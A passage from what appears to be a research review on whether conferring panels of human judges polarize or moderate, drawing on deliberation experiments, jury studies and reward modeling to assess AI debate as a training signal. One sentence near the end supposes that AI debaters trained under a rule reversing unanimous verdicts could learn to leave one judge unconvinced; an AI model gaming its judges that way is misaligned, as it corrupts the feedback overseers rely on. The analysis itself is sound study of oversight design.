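| Restrictive, like-minded groups | 0.36 | 0.41 | +0.05 | +0.01 |
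| Restrictive, mixed groups | 0.31 | 0.44 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| Permissive, like-minded groups | 0.75 | 0.77 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Permissive, mixed groups | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Restrictive, control group | 0.30 | 0.34 | +0.04 | – |
| Permissive, control group | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 | – |

Restrictive people who talked only to each other became more permissive, the opposite of what Sunstein's law predicts. Grönlund and colleagues conclude that the rules of deliberation curb polarization. However, both camps in the control group moved toward the middle without any discussion, which complicates this conclusion. Some of that movement may come from imprecise answers, as in the Deliberative Polls.

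After subtracting the drift, the restrictive like-minded groups moderated by only 0.01, while the permissive ones polarized by 0.06, as much as a typical group in the older laboratory experiments. The adjustment is rough because the like-minded groups and the control groups started from different positions. Restrictive people in like-minded groups started nearer the middle than those in the control group, so they probably drifted less, and discussion may have moderated them by more than 0.01. The permissive like-minded groups started further from the middle than their control group, so the adjustment is less likely to have exaggerated their polarization.

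All four sets of participants became more permissive relative to the control group. The same shift counts as moderation in a restrictive group and as polarization in a permissive one. The discussions moved everyone in the same direction, which explains these results better than a general tendency for groups to polarize or moderate.

The pull toward a permissive policy could have come from better arguments for it or from a feeling that permissive answers were more respectable. Participants answered anonymously, and three weeks later the restrictive people from like-minded groups had become still more permissive, reaching 0.44. Both facts suggest that people weren't just being polite on the day, but neither rules out a lasting wish to hold the respectable view.

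Mixing the camps clearly affected restrictive participants, who moved 0.13 in mixed groups and 0.05 in like-minded ones. By the end of the day, 20 of the 86 restrictive participants had crossed to the permissive side, 14 of them in mixed groups, and no one had crossed the other way.

In the mixed groups, the distance between the camps fell from 0.40 to 0.27. But because only one camp moved, the overall average rose from 0.51 to 0.57, which is further from neutral.

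A single member can also influence how others in the group change their views. In a statistical analysis of individual changes, restrictive participants who had an immigrant in their group moved about 0.06 further in the permissive direction than other factors would predict. Only 28 people were in that position, so the estimate is uncertain. A judge who had been on a transplant waiting list or had sold a kidney might have a similar effect on a kidney panel.

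Individual differences seem to be a poor guide to who will polarize. In *Who Polarizes?* (2018), Herne, Grönlund and Christensen expected people who knew more about an issue to polarize more, especially in like-minded groups. But *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) found that in the immigration experiment, people who became more extreme and people who became more moderate had similar socioeconomic, cognitive and affective profiles. A developer probably couldn't prevent polarization by screening out one type of judge.

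### Students who mostly agreed

The Finnish participants did not choose their groups and met only once. American students come closer to a natural like-minded group, since many share a campus and a political outlook. In *How College Students Can Depolarize*, Khan and Siu studied 541 current or former students who took part in an online event in the format of a Deliberative Poll in May 2021. Of these students, 61 percent were Democrats and 7 percent were Republicans. They discussed 12 proposals over two days. Stanford's software moderated the groups and limited each turn to 45 seconds, and the arguments for and against each proposal stayed on the screen.

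Average opinion moved toward the middle on seven of the 12 proposals, and the shift was significant on three: a regional minimum wage, a $15 minimum wage, and a national popular vote for president. Opinion became more extreme on several proposals about voting systems, such as ranked-choice voting. Seven is about the number one would expect to moderate if each proposal were equally likely to move either way. The result is therefore evidence against a strong law of polarization, but it does not show that groups generally moderate.

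Khan and Siu also report that 91 percent of the students moderated on at least one proposal. This is weak evidence of moderation because there were 12 proposals. If each answer had only a 20 percent chance of moving toward the middle, independently of the others, about 93 percent of students would moderate at least once.

All four economic proposals, which also included a universal basic income and a wealth tax, lost support among these mostly liberal students. Democrats at America in One Room had also moved away from several progressive economic proposals. As in Finland, the subject seems to have affected the direction of change, perhaps because supporters heard about costs they had not considered.

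Khan and Siu then compared groups that had at least one conservative member with groups that had none. Students in the groups with a conservative were more likely to moderate. In the other groups, opinions on the economic proposals still tended to stay the same or moderate, but some other opinions became more extreme. One dissenting member may therefore help a group moderate, but the study had no control group, so we can't tell how much opinions would have moved without discussion.

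### What the people at the table add to the briefing

If the briefing caused most of the effect in these experiments, conferring would add little for judges who have already read an AI debate. One way to test this is to give everyone in a room the same briefing and randomly assign them to tables. Differences between tables should then come from the people at them.

Cynthia Farrar and colleagues used this approach in 2009, in three randomized experiments. Apart from an adjustment for the location of the event, their model is:

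Opinion after = a + b₁ × (own opinion before) + b₂ × (tablemates' average opinion before)

If b₂ is positive, people end up nearer to the side their tablemates initially favoured, and if it is zero, their tablemates' initial views on a proposal don't affect their final opinion. Farrar and colleagues found that group composition had little effect.

*When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) used a much larger sample. In June 2010, AmericaSpeaks held public meetings in 19 cities on how to reduce the US budget deficit. Organizers seated people at random by handing out shuffled table-number cards at the door. The study covers 2,793 people at 339 tables, typically with ten people each. Participants read balanced material, watched videos and talked for most of the day, with a trained moderator at every table. They gave their opinions on six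 proposals privately before and after.

When Esterling and colleagues applied the 2009 model to these data, tablemates had a statistically significant effect on only two of the six proposals, and neither effect remained significant after a correction for running six tests. Because randomness in survey answers can hide a real effect, they built a model that separates each person's opinion into three parts: a general left-right position, a view of the particular proposal, and random error.

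In that model, tablemates mattered a good deal. People moved to the right at more conservative tables and to the left at more liberal ones. People at the same table also tended to change their minds together about particular proposals, in ways that ideology did not explain. Everyone had the same reading material, so these differences probably came from the conversation.

This method still measures only the part of the effect that varies between tables. Suppose every table discussing kidney sales moves from 0.60 to 0.52 because someone at each one points out that sellers would mostly be poor. The model would show no effect of tablemates, even though the conversation caused the whole change. To measure a shift common to all tables, a developer would need a group of judges who read the debate but never confer.

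The Finnish results suggest that facts from a briefing are not the main cause of attitude change. The share of immigration questions that participants answered correctly rose from 43 to 63 percent over the day, with similar gains in every type of group. Yet neither what people knew nor how much they learned explained how their attitudes changed. But the briefing was thin and left out disputed topics such as crime and unemployment. A written argument about those topics might have had more effect.

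Some evidence suggests that discussion adds little. University students who discussed the ethics of nanotechnology in groups ended up with much the same attitudes as classmates who considered the same cases alone. Few of them had thought much about nanotechnology, so they probably had little to tell each other. Judges of a debate about kidney sales would know more about poverty or illness from their own lives, so the comparison may understate what conferring would add.

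### A pull toward the table is not yet polarization

Esterling and colleagues describe their results as inconsistent with Sunstein's law, which they reasoned would make conservatives at conservative tables especially conservative and liberals at liberal tables especially liberal. They found instead that tablemates had about the same effect on liberals, moderates and conservatives. The team got similar results when it repeated the analysis on a 2007 event about health care in California.

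This is good evidence against one form of polarization, in which people respond more strongly to their allies than other people do, but it doesn't show whether the average opinion at a table became more extreme, as the law of group polarization predicts.

The 2009 model shows why. Measure each opinion as a distance from neutral, so that 0.60 becomes +0.10, and set a to zero. Averaging the equation over everyone at the table gives:

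Table's average after = (b₁ + b₂) × table's average before

A table polarizes if b₁ + b₂ is more than 1 and moderates if it is less than 1. If b₁ is 0.7, a table that starts at 0.60 ends at 0.59 when b₂ is 0.2 and at 0.61 when b₂ is 0.4. The first table moderates and the second polarizes, even though at both tables people influence each other and liberals respond to their tablemates as much as conservatives do.

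Another finding by Esterling and colleagues fits moderation better than polarization. Among people who thought their discussion was informative, liberals tended to move toward spending cuts and conservatives toward taxing the rich. But people rated their own discussions, so they might have called them informative because they had been persuaded.

### Moderators and rules

Every group in the immigration experiment had a moderator and rules, so its results cannot isolate their effect. A later Finnish experiment varied them. For *Samtal om svenskan* (2018), Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues brought together 187 Finnish speakers to discuss the status of Swedish, Finland's other national language, which Finnish-speaking pupils have to study at school. All the groups were like-minded, either for or against a strong role for Swedish. They talked for two hours in November 2014, face to face or online,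 and everyone received the same neutral fact sheet.

The researchers randomly assigned half the groups to have a moderator who guided the discussion and five written rules. The rules asked people to take part equally, give reasons, respect each other, and try to see the matter from other points of view. They also stated that no opinion was right or wrong. The other groups had no rules and a moderator who did not guide the discussion.

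Participants answered 14 questions before and after. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, polarization was:

| Camp | With active moderator and rules | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Against a strong role for Swedish | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| For a strong role for Swedish | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Both camps | −0.01 | +0.02 |

Both camps became more extreme in groups without discussion rules, but neither did in groups with them. The contrast was clearest on the factual claim that bilingualism benefits Finland economically. Among opponents of Swedish, agreement with this claim rose by 0.05 in the groups with rules and fell by 0.08 in the groups without them. *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019) also concludes that free discussion polarized like-minded groups and that deliberative norms prevented this.

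Random assignment makes this the most direct evidence that the way people run a discussion affects polarization. But the effect is small, a difference of about 0.03, or half a typical laboratory shift. Lindell and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a change in the expected direction, and a looser significance threshold than usual. The overall difference between the two types of group would still be significant under a stricter test, but the polarization of the anti-Swedish camp alone would not.

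The experiment tested the moderator and the rules together, so either could have caused the difference. Lindell and colleagues suggest that like-minded people have little reason to question their own arguments, and that a moderator can remind them that people outside the group disagree, perhaps with good reason. An AI debate might have a similar effect, because judges who agree with each other still have the losing side's argument in front of them. But they might not look at it again unless asked.

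The rules may matter more than how active the moderator is. In the nanotechnology classes, students with an active facilitator ended up with much the same attitudes as students with a passive one. If the rules do matter more, a developer could give judges a page of instructions instead of paying for a moderator for each panel.

Moderating with software is another cheap option. In a Finnish citizens' parliament with 671 participants, Fishkin, Grönlund and colleagues randomly assigned people to human moderators in person, human moderators online, or automated moderation. This allows a comparison between software and human moderators, but not between moderated and unmoderated groups, because every group was moderated.

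### Two-sided briefings

In the Swedish-language experiment, the groups without rules polarized even though they had read the same neutral material as everyone else. A neutral fact sheet is therefore not enough to keep like-minded people from polarizing. The votes of US appeals judges on single-party panels also support this conclusion.

A fact sheet about Swedish, unlike arguments for each side, may leave a like-minded group with no more opposing reasons than it had before. The students in the 2021 event could see opposing arguments throughout their discussions, and their opinions moderated about as often as they polarized. But they also had a software moderator and did not have to reach agreement, so the arguments may not explain the result.

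The Finnish experiments gave every group the same briefing, so they cannot show how much the briefing reduced polarization. A developer could test this by having some kidney panels read only the question before conferring and others read the full AI debate. If the persuasive-arguments theory is right, the panels that read only the question should polarize more.

### Whether the group has to agree

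In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe tested whether requiring groups to agree makes them more extreme. They compared two decision rules in a dictator game, in which people divide money and the recipient has no say. *Deliberation and Polarization* reports that 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. The game had three rounds, including one in which groups decided after discussion and a later one in which participants returned to deciding alone.

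Some groups were made up of people with similar preferences about the division, and others mixed selfish and generous people. Some groups had to decide unanimously, while others used the median rule, under which the middle proposal wins. For example, if three people want to keep 40, 50 and 100 percent of the money, the group keeps 50 percent, and the person who wants everything gains nothing by refusing to compromise.

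Discussion moderated decisions under both rules and in both kinds of group. Selfish people in mixed groups changed most, but even all-selfish groups chose less extreme divisions than their members had alone. Generous people in mixed groups kept slightly more for themselves.

The requirement to agree therefore doesn't always polarize a group. Groups also tended to decide unanimously under the median rule, which didn't require agreement, so judges could still feel obliged to agree even if a developer drops the consensus rule.

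The moderation disappeared when people went back to deciding alone. Jachimowicz and Puppe attribute the moderation to social norms, which would explain why it ended when the group did. In the 1969 experiment on de Gaulle, by contrast, students kept their stronger opinions after the group had agreed. People have an obvious reason to later take back money they gave up to satisfy a group, but no such reason to abandon an improved opinion of a politician.

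Whether a group polarizes or moderates may depend on what it thinks is proper. When people divide money, the familiar standard of a fair split lies between keeping everything and giving everything away. Judges of a debate on kidney sales have no such standard, and they might come to see a firm position as the decent one. That would fit the slightly firmer ratings that groups in Buenos Aires agreed on for the moral stories.

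### Declaring a position

Agreement is easier to see when people announce which side they are on. Teger and Pruitt's experiment showed that learning others' positions can shift opinions even without discussion.

The Finnish researchers avoided part of this problem by not telling participants beforehand how they had formed the groups. People in the Swedish-language experiment knew they would discuss Swedish with others, but learned only afterwards that the researchers had grouped them with people who agreed with them. They could presumably work this out from the conversation, but nobody began with a label that could lead them to speak for one side.

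Private surveys at the end do not remove the influence of positions people have already announced. Participants in the budget meetings filled in the last survey alone, and Esterling and colleagues argue that social pressure therefore cannot explain the influence of tablemates. Answering alone does make people less likely to conform deliberately. But someone who has spent a day among confident conservatives may have come to doubt a liberal view without hearing a better argument, and would report that doubt in private too.

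None of these experiments randomly assigned moderated groups to declare their positions or keep them private, so we don't know how much declaring positions would affect a panel. Still, asking judges to keep their ratings out of the discussion takes almost no effort.

### What a panel already has and what the developer must add

The table gives the likely effect of each feature on a panel's average rating. "Outward" stands for polarization and "inward" for moderation.

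| Feature | Likely direction | Strength of evidence | On a debate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who start on the same side | Outward in Colorado and in unmoderated Finnish groups; mixed results with a moderator and rules | Moderate | Present by default when the public leans heavily one way |
| Members from both sides | Camps move closer together; the average can go either way | Moderate | Present by default when the public is divided; otherwise the developer must select for it |
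| A subject on which discussion favours one side | Toward that side, so inward or outward depending on where the panel starts | Moderate for the pattern, weak for its cause | Comes with the question |
| Active moderator and written rules | Inward, by about 0.03 in like-minded groups | Moderate: one randomized experiment that tested both together | Must be added |
| Two-sided briefing | Probably inward, but neutral facts alone did not prevent polarization | Weak: the Finnish experiments gave every group the same briefing | Present by default, as the AI debate |
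| Requirement to agree | Toward whatever the group considers proper | Mixed: inward when people divided money, outward in some opinion studies | Absent unless the developer adds it, though judges may try to agree anyway |
| Positions declared early | Outward in groups that lean one way | Moderate in laboratory groups, weak for moderated ones | Likely unless the developer tells judges to wait |
| Private final vote | Reduces pressure to conform, in either direction | Moderate | Must be added |

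## How conferring changes the verdict a panel returns

Whether a discussion changes the winner depends on each judge's opinion beforehand and on how the developer turns the judges' opinions into a verdict. Two discussions can therefore shift a panel's average opinion by the same amount when only one of them changes the winner.

### The same shift, different verdicts

Suppose five judges rate legal kidney sales at 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and each votes yes with a rating above 0.5. Here are two invented outcomes of their discussion:

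| | Ratings | Average | Votes, yes to no | Vote share for yes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before conferring | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.60 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | Yes |
| After polarizing | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.70 | 5 to 0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| After moderating | 0.4, 0.45, 0.45, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | 2 to 3 | 0.4 | No |

Polarization and moderation each move the average by 0.1. If the developer scores debaters by who wins, polarization doesn't change the result, but moderation turns a win for the debater arguing yes into a loss. If the developer scores them by vote share, polarization raises that debater's score by 0.2 and moderation lowers it by 0.4.

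Polarization usually widens the margin because it moves ratings further from the midpoint in the majority's direction and may win over dissenters. Moderation moves ratings toward the midpoint, where a small change of opinion can flip a vote. With an odd number of judges, the winner changes only when the middle rating crosses 0.5. In this example, the middle rating starts at 0.6, and polarization raises it to 0.7, while moderation lowers it to 0.45 and changes the winner.

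The pattern can reverse when the average and the majority are on opposite sides. Suppose three judges mildly favour legal sale at 0.55, and two strongly oppose it at 0.10. Before they confer, yes wins by three votes to two, but the average rating is 0.37, so averaging would return no. Polarization would lower that average further. If the three supporters slip to 0.45, the panel polarizes by 0.06 and yes loses by five votes to none. If the two opponents soften to 0.30 instead, the panel moderates and yes still wins the vote.

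Polarization can also narrow the voting margin. If the first panel ends at 0.4, 0.45, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, its average has risen to 0.71, but its majority has shrunk to three against two.

### Many panels from a divided public

Suppose that 55 percent of the public would vote yes after reading the debate and 45 percent would vote no. The developer draws many panels of seven at random. If the judges vote separately, 55 percent of the pooled votes are for yes.

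If each panel instead confers and every judge joins the panel's initial majority, about 61 percent of panels vote 7–0 for yes and about 39 percent vote 7–0 for no. The 61 percent is the probability that a random panel starts with at least four judges who support yes.

The table shows what the developer would record, assuming that supporters rate legal sale at 0.7, opponents rate it at 0.3, and judges who change sides adopt the other side's rating. The standard deviation across panels is in brackets.

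| Basis of the training signal | Separate votes | After each panel moves to its majority |
|---|---|---|
| Winner (1 if yes, 0 if no) | 0.61 (0.49) | 0.61 (0.49) |
| Vote share for yes | 0.55 (0.19) | 0.61 (0.49) |
| Average rating | 0.52 (0.08) | 0.54 (0.20) |

A developer who records only winners loses nothing further when panels confer in this way, because a four-to-three majority already counts the same as a unanimous one. If the developer records vote shares instead, conferring shifts the average by six points and makes the results much noisier. A single judge's vote has a standard deviation of 0.50, and the vote share of a seven-judge panel that always ends in agreement varies almost as much. The developer would therefore need nearly seven times as many panels to estimate the average as precisely as with separate votes.

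If only one panel hears each debate, the developer sees a unanimous verdict and cannot tell that another panel might have been unanimous the other way. With 80 percent of the public in favour, about 97 percent of panels would vote unanimously for yes and 3 percent unanimously for no.

These rules also change which arguments are worth making. Suppose an argument raises public support for yes from 55 to 56 percent. If judges vote separately and debaters are scored by vote share, the argument adds 0.01 to the expected score of the debater arguing yes. If each panel of seven adopts its majority's view, it adds about 0.02, because it often tips a close panel. At 80 percent support, where few panels are close, a one-point gain adds only about 0.006. Debaters would therefore learn most from small gains on evenly divided questions and have less reason to answer a small minority's objections.

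### What a model learns from split votes

Developers often train a reward model, which predicts human preferences and then scores new answers. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, describe the standard version, called Bradley-Terry. It gives each answer a reward and assumes that the probability p of people preferring the first answer depends only on the difference m between the two rewards:

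p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ), which gives m = ln(p / (1 − p))

A vote share of 55 percent corresponds to a margin of 0.20, and 61 percent to 0.44, so conferring would more than double the margin in the example above. If 80 percent of the public were in favour, the margin would rise from 1.39 to about 3.4. No finite margin fits a unanimous vote exactly, so a single unanimous panel pushes the model toward ever greater certainty.

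According to Fang and colleagues, developers usually replace split votes with the majority's choice. A four-to-three vote then has the same effect on training as a seven-to-none vote, even if the judges never talked. Keeping judges apart to preserve their disagreement is therefore pointless if the developer discards the vote shares. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the step from many labels to one training target as a problem of social choice, the study of how to combine people's preferences. This approach suits questions about contested values better than treating every dissenting vote as a measurement error.

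Even an accurate vote share leaves out how strongly judges feel. Four judges at 0.55 and three at 0.45 produce the same share as four at 1.0 and three at 0.0, and Bradley-Terry gives both panels the same small margin. Fang and colleagues instead estimate an average reward and a variance for each answer. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because doubling every reward and every standard deviation leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so they add two yes-or-no labels for whether an answer passes a low and a high quality threshold. Their method predicted preferences better than the alternatives on four datasets with divided opinions. Judges who both rate and vote on answers could supply similar information.

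A developer can also train on individual votes without averaging them. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, show that drawing a new random vote for each example on each pass through the data has the same expected training objective as using vote shares. On an image-labelling task with only a few votes per image, using individual votes worked better. But if a panel confers until it is unanimous, every draw gives the same vote, so this method can't recover any disagreement that conferring removed.

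A model trained on vote shares does not necessarily learn which questions divide people. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, training on vote shares changed which comments the models got right more than it improved their overall agreement with the annotators. The models were only slightly better than a simple word-count baseline at identifying the comments that people disagreed about. A developer who needs to know that a question such as kidney sales is contested should keep the votes themselves.

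### Social decision schemes

Real panels do not always adopt the initial majority's view. The psychologist James Davis provided a general way to describe what they do in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). A social decision scheme gives, for each possible split of first votes, the probability of each final verdict. If πᵢ is the probability that a panel starts with split i, and dᵢⱼ is the probability that such a panel returns verdict j, then:

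Probability of verdict j = Σᵢ πᵢdᵢⱼ

The first term depends on the public and the size of the panel, the second on what happens in the discussion. With panels of seven from the public split 55 to 45, four simple schemes give these results:

| Scheme | Yes | No | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel adopts the first vote of one judge, chosen at random | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| The initial majority wins | 61% | 39% | 0% |
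| Two-thirds must favour yes at the start; otherwise the verdict is no | 32% | 68% | 0% |
| Two-thirds must favour one side at the start; otherwise there is no verdict | 32% | 15% | 53% |

In the third row, most of the public favours yes but most panels return no. This can happen even without a formal rule if the judges think the side proposing a change in the law should bear the burden of proof, and doubters win the close discussions.

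Panels that reach no verdict can also distort the result. In the last row, yes wins 67 percent of the remaining cases if the developer discards these panels.

### What juries do with their first votes

Carro and colleagues imposed a consensus rule only on AI judges, so the best evidence on how people behave under one comes from juries. For the classic study, *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed the first ballot in each. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reports that the first-ballot majority got its verdict more than 90 percent of the time. Sunstein's law, which *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* (Sunstein, 2007) applies to juries, predicts much the same. But the jurors had to agree, so the figure does not show that they privately became more extreme.

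It may also overstate the power of opinions formed before discussion. In *The Hung Jury*, a study of 382 felony trials by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, about two in ten jurors said their jury took its first ballot at the start of deliberations, another four in ten said early on, and the rest said in the middle or later. Many first ballots therefore already reflect some persuasion. The two-ballot procedure avoids this problem.

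Large majorities sometimes lose. In the same 382 trials, 89 juries began with a strong majority for conviction, and 11 of them acquitted. Of the 71 that began with a strong majority for acquittal, three convicted.

Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr found a larger difference when they combined 12 studies in 1988, most of them of mock juries. When two-thirds of the jurors initially favoured acquittal, the jury acquitted 94 percent of the time. When two-thirds favoured conviction, it convicted only 67 percent of the time. Devine and colleagues later extended this analysis. These are their results for juries of six, again mostly mock juries:

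| First votes, guilty to not guilty | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 82.9% | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 to 2 | 44.9% | 19.7% | 35.3% |
| 3 to 3 | 14.8% | 51.9% | 33.3% |
| 2 to 4 | 3.5% | 79.4% | 17.2% |
| 1 to 5 | 0.5% | 92.2% | 7.3% |

The table is a social decision scheme estimated from data, so it can be applied to any population of potential jurors. Suppose 55 percent of them would vote to convict. Random juries of six that followed the table would convict about 32 percent of the time, acquit about 43 percent, and otherwise reach no verdict. Most juries that reached a verdict would therefore acquit, even though most potential jurors favored conviction.

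The tilt toward acquittal is probably weaker in real trials than in mock juries. Kalven and Zeisel found that half of ten evenly split juries convicted, and a later study found that 71 percent of 24 such juries did. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that the way researchers coded the field studies hid some of the tilt. After correcting for this, they found a tilt in real trials too, but a smaller one. They suggest that the evidence in real trials is more often one-sided, which would weaken the tilt.

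Jurors have a legal reason to favour acquittal, since the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges of an AI debate on kidney sales have no such standard unless the developer gives them one. Kenton and colleagues imposed a partial burden of proof by instructing their mathematics judge to count a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced outside result without proving it. On a question of contested values, an instruction to reject a proposal unless its supporters have proved their case could similarly tilt a conferring panel towards rejection.

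### How a majority prevails

The majority's advantage comes partly from having more people to make its arguments. In a 1984 experiment, Garold Stasser and colleagues formed mock juries with a two-thirds majority and had two members of that majority argue for the other verdict. The number of arguments on each side explained changes of mind better than the initial vote count. Other mock-jury research suggests that arguments matter most early, while pressure from the larger side explains later votes.

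Voting order can also matter. In another experiment with evenly split juries of six, those that voted one at a time acquitted 75 percent of the time when the jurors for acquittal voted first, and 61 percent of the time when the jurors for conviction did. Juries that voted all at once acquitted 69 percent of the time. Asking judges to announce their votes one at a time could therefore favour the debater whose supporters speak first.

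Dissenters can resist a majority better if they first meet in a smaller group where they outnumber the other side. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori gave juries of six a case that could end in a death sentence, with four members on one side and two on the other. Some juries first split into groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group. After rejoining, these juries generally failed to agree and never chose death, while juries that met as six from the start usually chose it. A developer who splits a panel into smaller groups before a joint discussion could change its verdict without changing its members or the debate.

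### When one direction has the better lines

In the damage-award study by Schkade and colleagues, the effect of discussion depended on the response scale. Mock jurors judged how severely to punish a company and how many dollars of punitive damages it should pay. Discussion raised high severity ratings and lowered low ones, as Sunstein's law predicts, but it pushed dollar awards upward. A jury's award tended to exceed the amount its median juror had chosen beforehand. In 27 percent of cases, according to Sunstein, it was at least as high as the highest individual award.

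Schkade and colleagues attribute the upward shift in dollar awards to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. Ordinary polarization partly cancels out when panels lean in different directions, but this kind of shift does not. If every panel moves upward, using more panels only gives a more precise estimate of the inflated figure. Discussion also made the dollar awards more erratic.

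In some studies that Devine and colleagues review, the median juror's preferred award predicted the jury's final award well. Deliberation could still have raised the awards, because a good predictor can be consistently too low. If every jury awarded one and a half times its median juror's figure, the median would still predict every award exactly.

Conferring might raise the amount judges choose in an AI debate about how much to pay a kidney seller, since a larger payment can sound more respectful of the seller's sacrifice. A rating between 0 and 1 limits how far conferring can move a panel's verdict, but one side of a yes-or-no question may also have arguments that are especially persuasive in conversation.

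### Majority rules and hung panels

As Povilonis (2026) notes, 49 American states require a unanimous jury both to convict and to acquit in serious criminal cases. If the jurors can't agree, the jury hangs and there is no verdict. In Kalven and Zeisel's sample, this happened in 5.5 percent of trials. Later research found an average of 6.2 percent in state courts in large urban areas, with individual courts ranging from 0.1 to 14.8 percent.

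Juries hang most often on close cases. In Kalven and Zeisel's study, 10 percent of juries hung when the judge thought guilt was a close question, compared with 2 percent when the evidence was clear and easy to follow. A consensus rule for AI debates would therefore fail most often on close questions, where a developer most needs a panel.

Majority rules produce more verdicts than a unanimity requirement. Two states that accepted verdicts with one or two dissenters had about half as many hung juries as the others. But Hans and colleagues note that juries under majority rules assess the evidence less thoroughly, since they can stop once they have enough votes. A developer could have a panel talk for a fixed time and then decide by a majority of private votes, which removes the incentive to stop early.

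If a panel hangs, the developer has to decide how to score it. Kalven and Zeisel counted half of their hung juries as convictions and half as acquittals in their main results, much as a developer might record a score of 0.5. But among the 48 hung juries whose final votes they knew, 63 percent had a majority for conviction, 24 percent for acquittal, and 13 percent were evenly split. Recording the judges' final private votes would show how a hung panel was divided.

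A unanimity rule can also lead judges to vote against their own view. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote*, the economist Timothy Feddersen explains that a juror's vote decides the verdict only when all the others have voted to convict. A juror who leans toward acquittal may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that so many colleagues probably know something. This reasoning makes sense for questions of fact but not for contested values.

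### Unanimity as a warning

Dewan argues in *When Consensus Acquits* that a panel's unanimous verdict can be weaker than a verdict with one dissenter if somebody may have captured the court. The argument draws on Talmudic law, under which the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict.

In Dewan's model, a court has n judges. With probability 1 − λ they are free, and each independently reaches the right view with probability p, which is above one half. With probability λ the court is captured, and everyone votes to convict whether or not the accused is guilty. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a vote is if the accused is guilty with how probable it is if the accused is innocent:

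- With k votes to convict, where k is less than n: (p / (1 − p))²ᵏ⁻ⁿ
- With all n votes to convict: ((1 − λ)pⁿ + λ) / ((1 − λ)(1 − p)ⁿ + λ)

If seven judges are each independently right 70 percent of the time, a six-to-one vote for guilt favours guilt by about 69 to 1, and a unanimous vote by about 377 to 1. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the court is captured, meaning that all seven vote guilty whatever the evidence, the unanimous figure drops to about 9 to 1. The six-to-one figure does not change, because a captured court never produces a dissent. A unanimous vote becomes weaker evidence than a six-to-one vote once the chance of capture passes about one in a thousand.

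The result assumes that a captured court votes unanimously whatever the truth is. An ordinary cascade does not fit the model, because its direction still depends partly on what the first speakers noticed. The result also assumes that a dissent is hard to fake, because otherwise whoever captured the court would arrange one.

Dewan's model covers courts that defer to one dominant member as well as courts that are bribed. Bribery is unlikely on a panel about kidney sales, but the judges might all paste the transcript into the same AI system and copy its answer. The likelihood ratio does not apply here, because no verdict on a contested value is correct in the way that a finding of guilt is. A developer can still check whether panels agree suspiciously often. Seven people drawn at random from a public split 55 to 45 would all vote the same way only about 2 percent of the time.

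The check uses votes cast before the judges confer, because free judges may well agree after a discussion. If the developer imposes a consensus rule and keeps only the agreed verdict, every result is unanimous and there is nothing to check. A suspicious first ballot is a better reason to investigate than to reverse the verdict. In Dewan's model, where unanimous convictions are reversed, a free judge who wants a conviction and sees that everyone else has voted for it will vote to acquit so that the conviction stands. AI debaters trained under a similar rule could learn to leave one judge unconvinced.

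Counting votes does not protect against a packed panel, where someone has chosen enough members to win every time and can let the others dissent. Dewan gives the example of Poland's constitutional court after 2015. If a developer recruits most of its judges from people who favour legal kidney sales, the votes may look healthily divided, but the panel will still support legal sales. Preventing this depends on who selects the judges and how.

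## What experiments with judges of AI debates have found

Juries and citizens' forums are only indirect guides to how judges of an AI debate would behave. The closest test is an experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people read a debate between two AI systems, judged it, discussed it and judged it again. Their accuracy rose after they read the debate but did not rise further after they discussed it.

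### People who read a debate and then talked

Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and kept the responses of 507. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions, ten on each of ten topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each question, judges chose between a true statement and a false one. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (true) or only paid for exploratory research and then lost interest (false). Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

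About half the judges began with a false belief about the topic as a whole, for example, that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. This balance let the researchers see how often a debate corrected judges and how often it misled them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

| How people judged | Before the debate | After the debate | After conferring |
|---|---|---|---|
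| Alone | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Alone, with one AI adviser instead of a debate | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Conferring with other people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Conferring with two AI judges | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Majority vote of three people | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Vote of three people, weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |

The AI adviser argued for the statement researchers had assigned to it, whether true or false, and the judge could ask it questions. People who used it became more confident, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, but no more accurate. A debate raised the accuracy of people judging alone by a statistically significant 16 percentage points.

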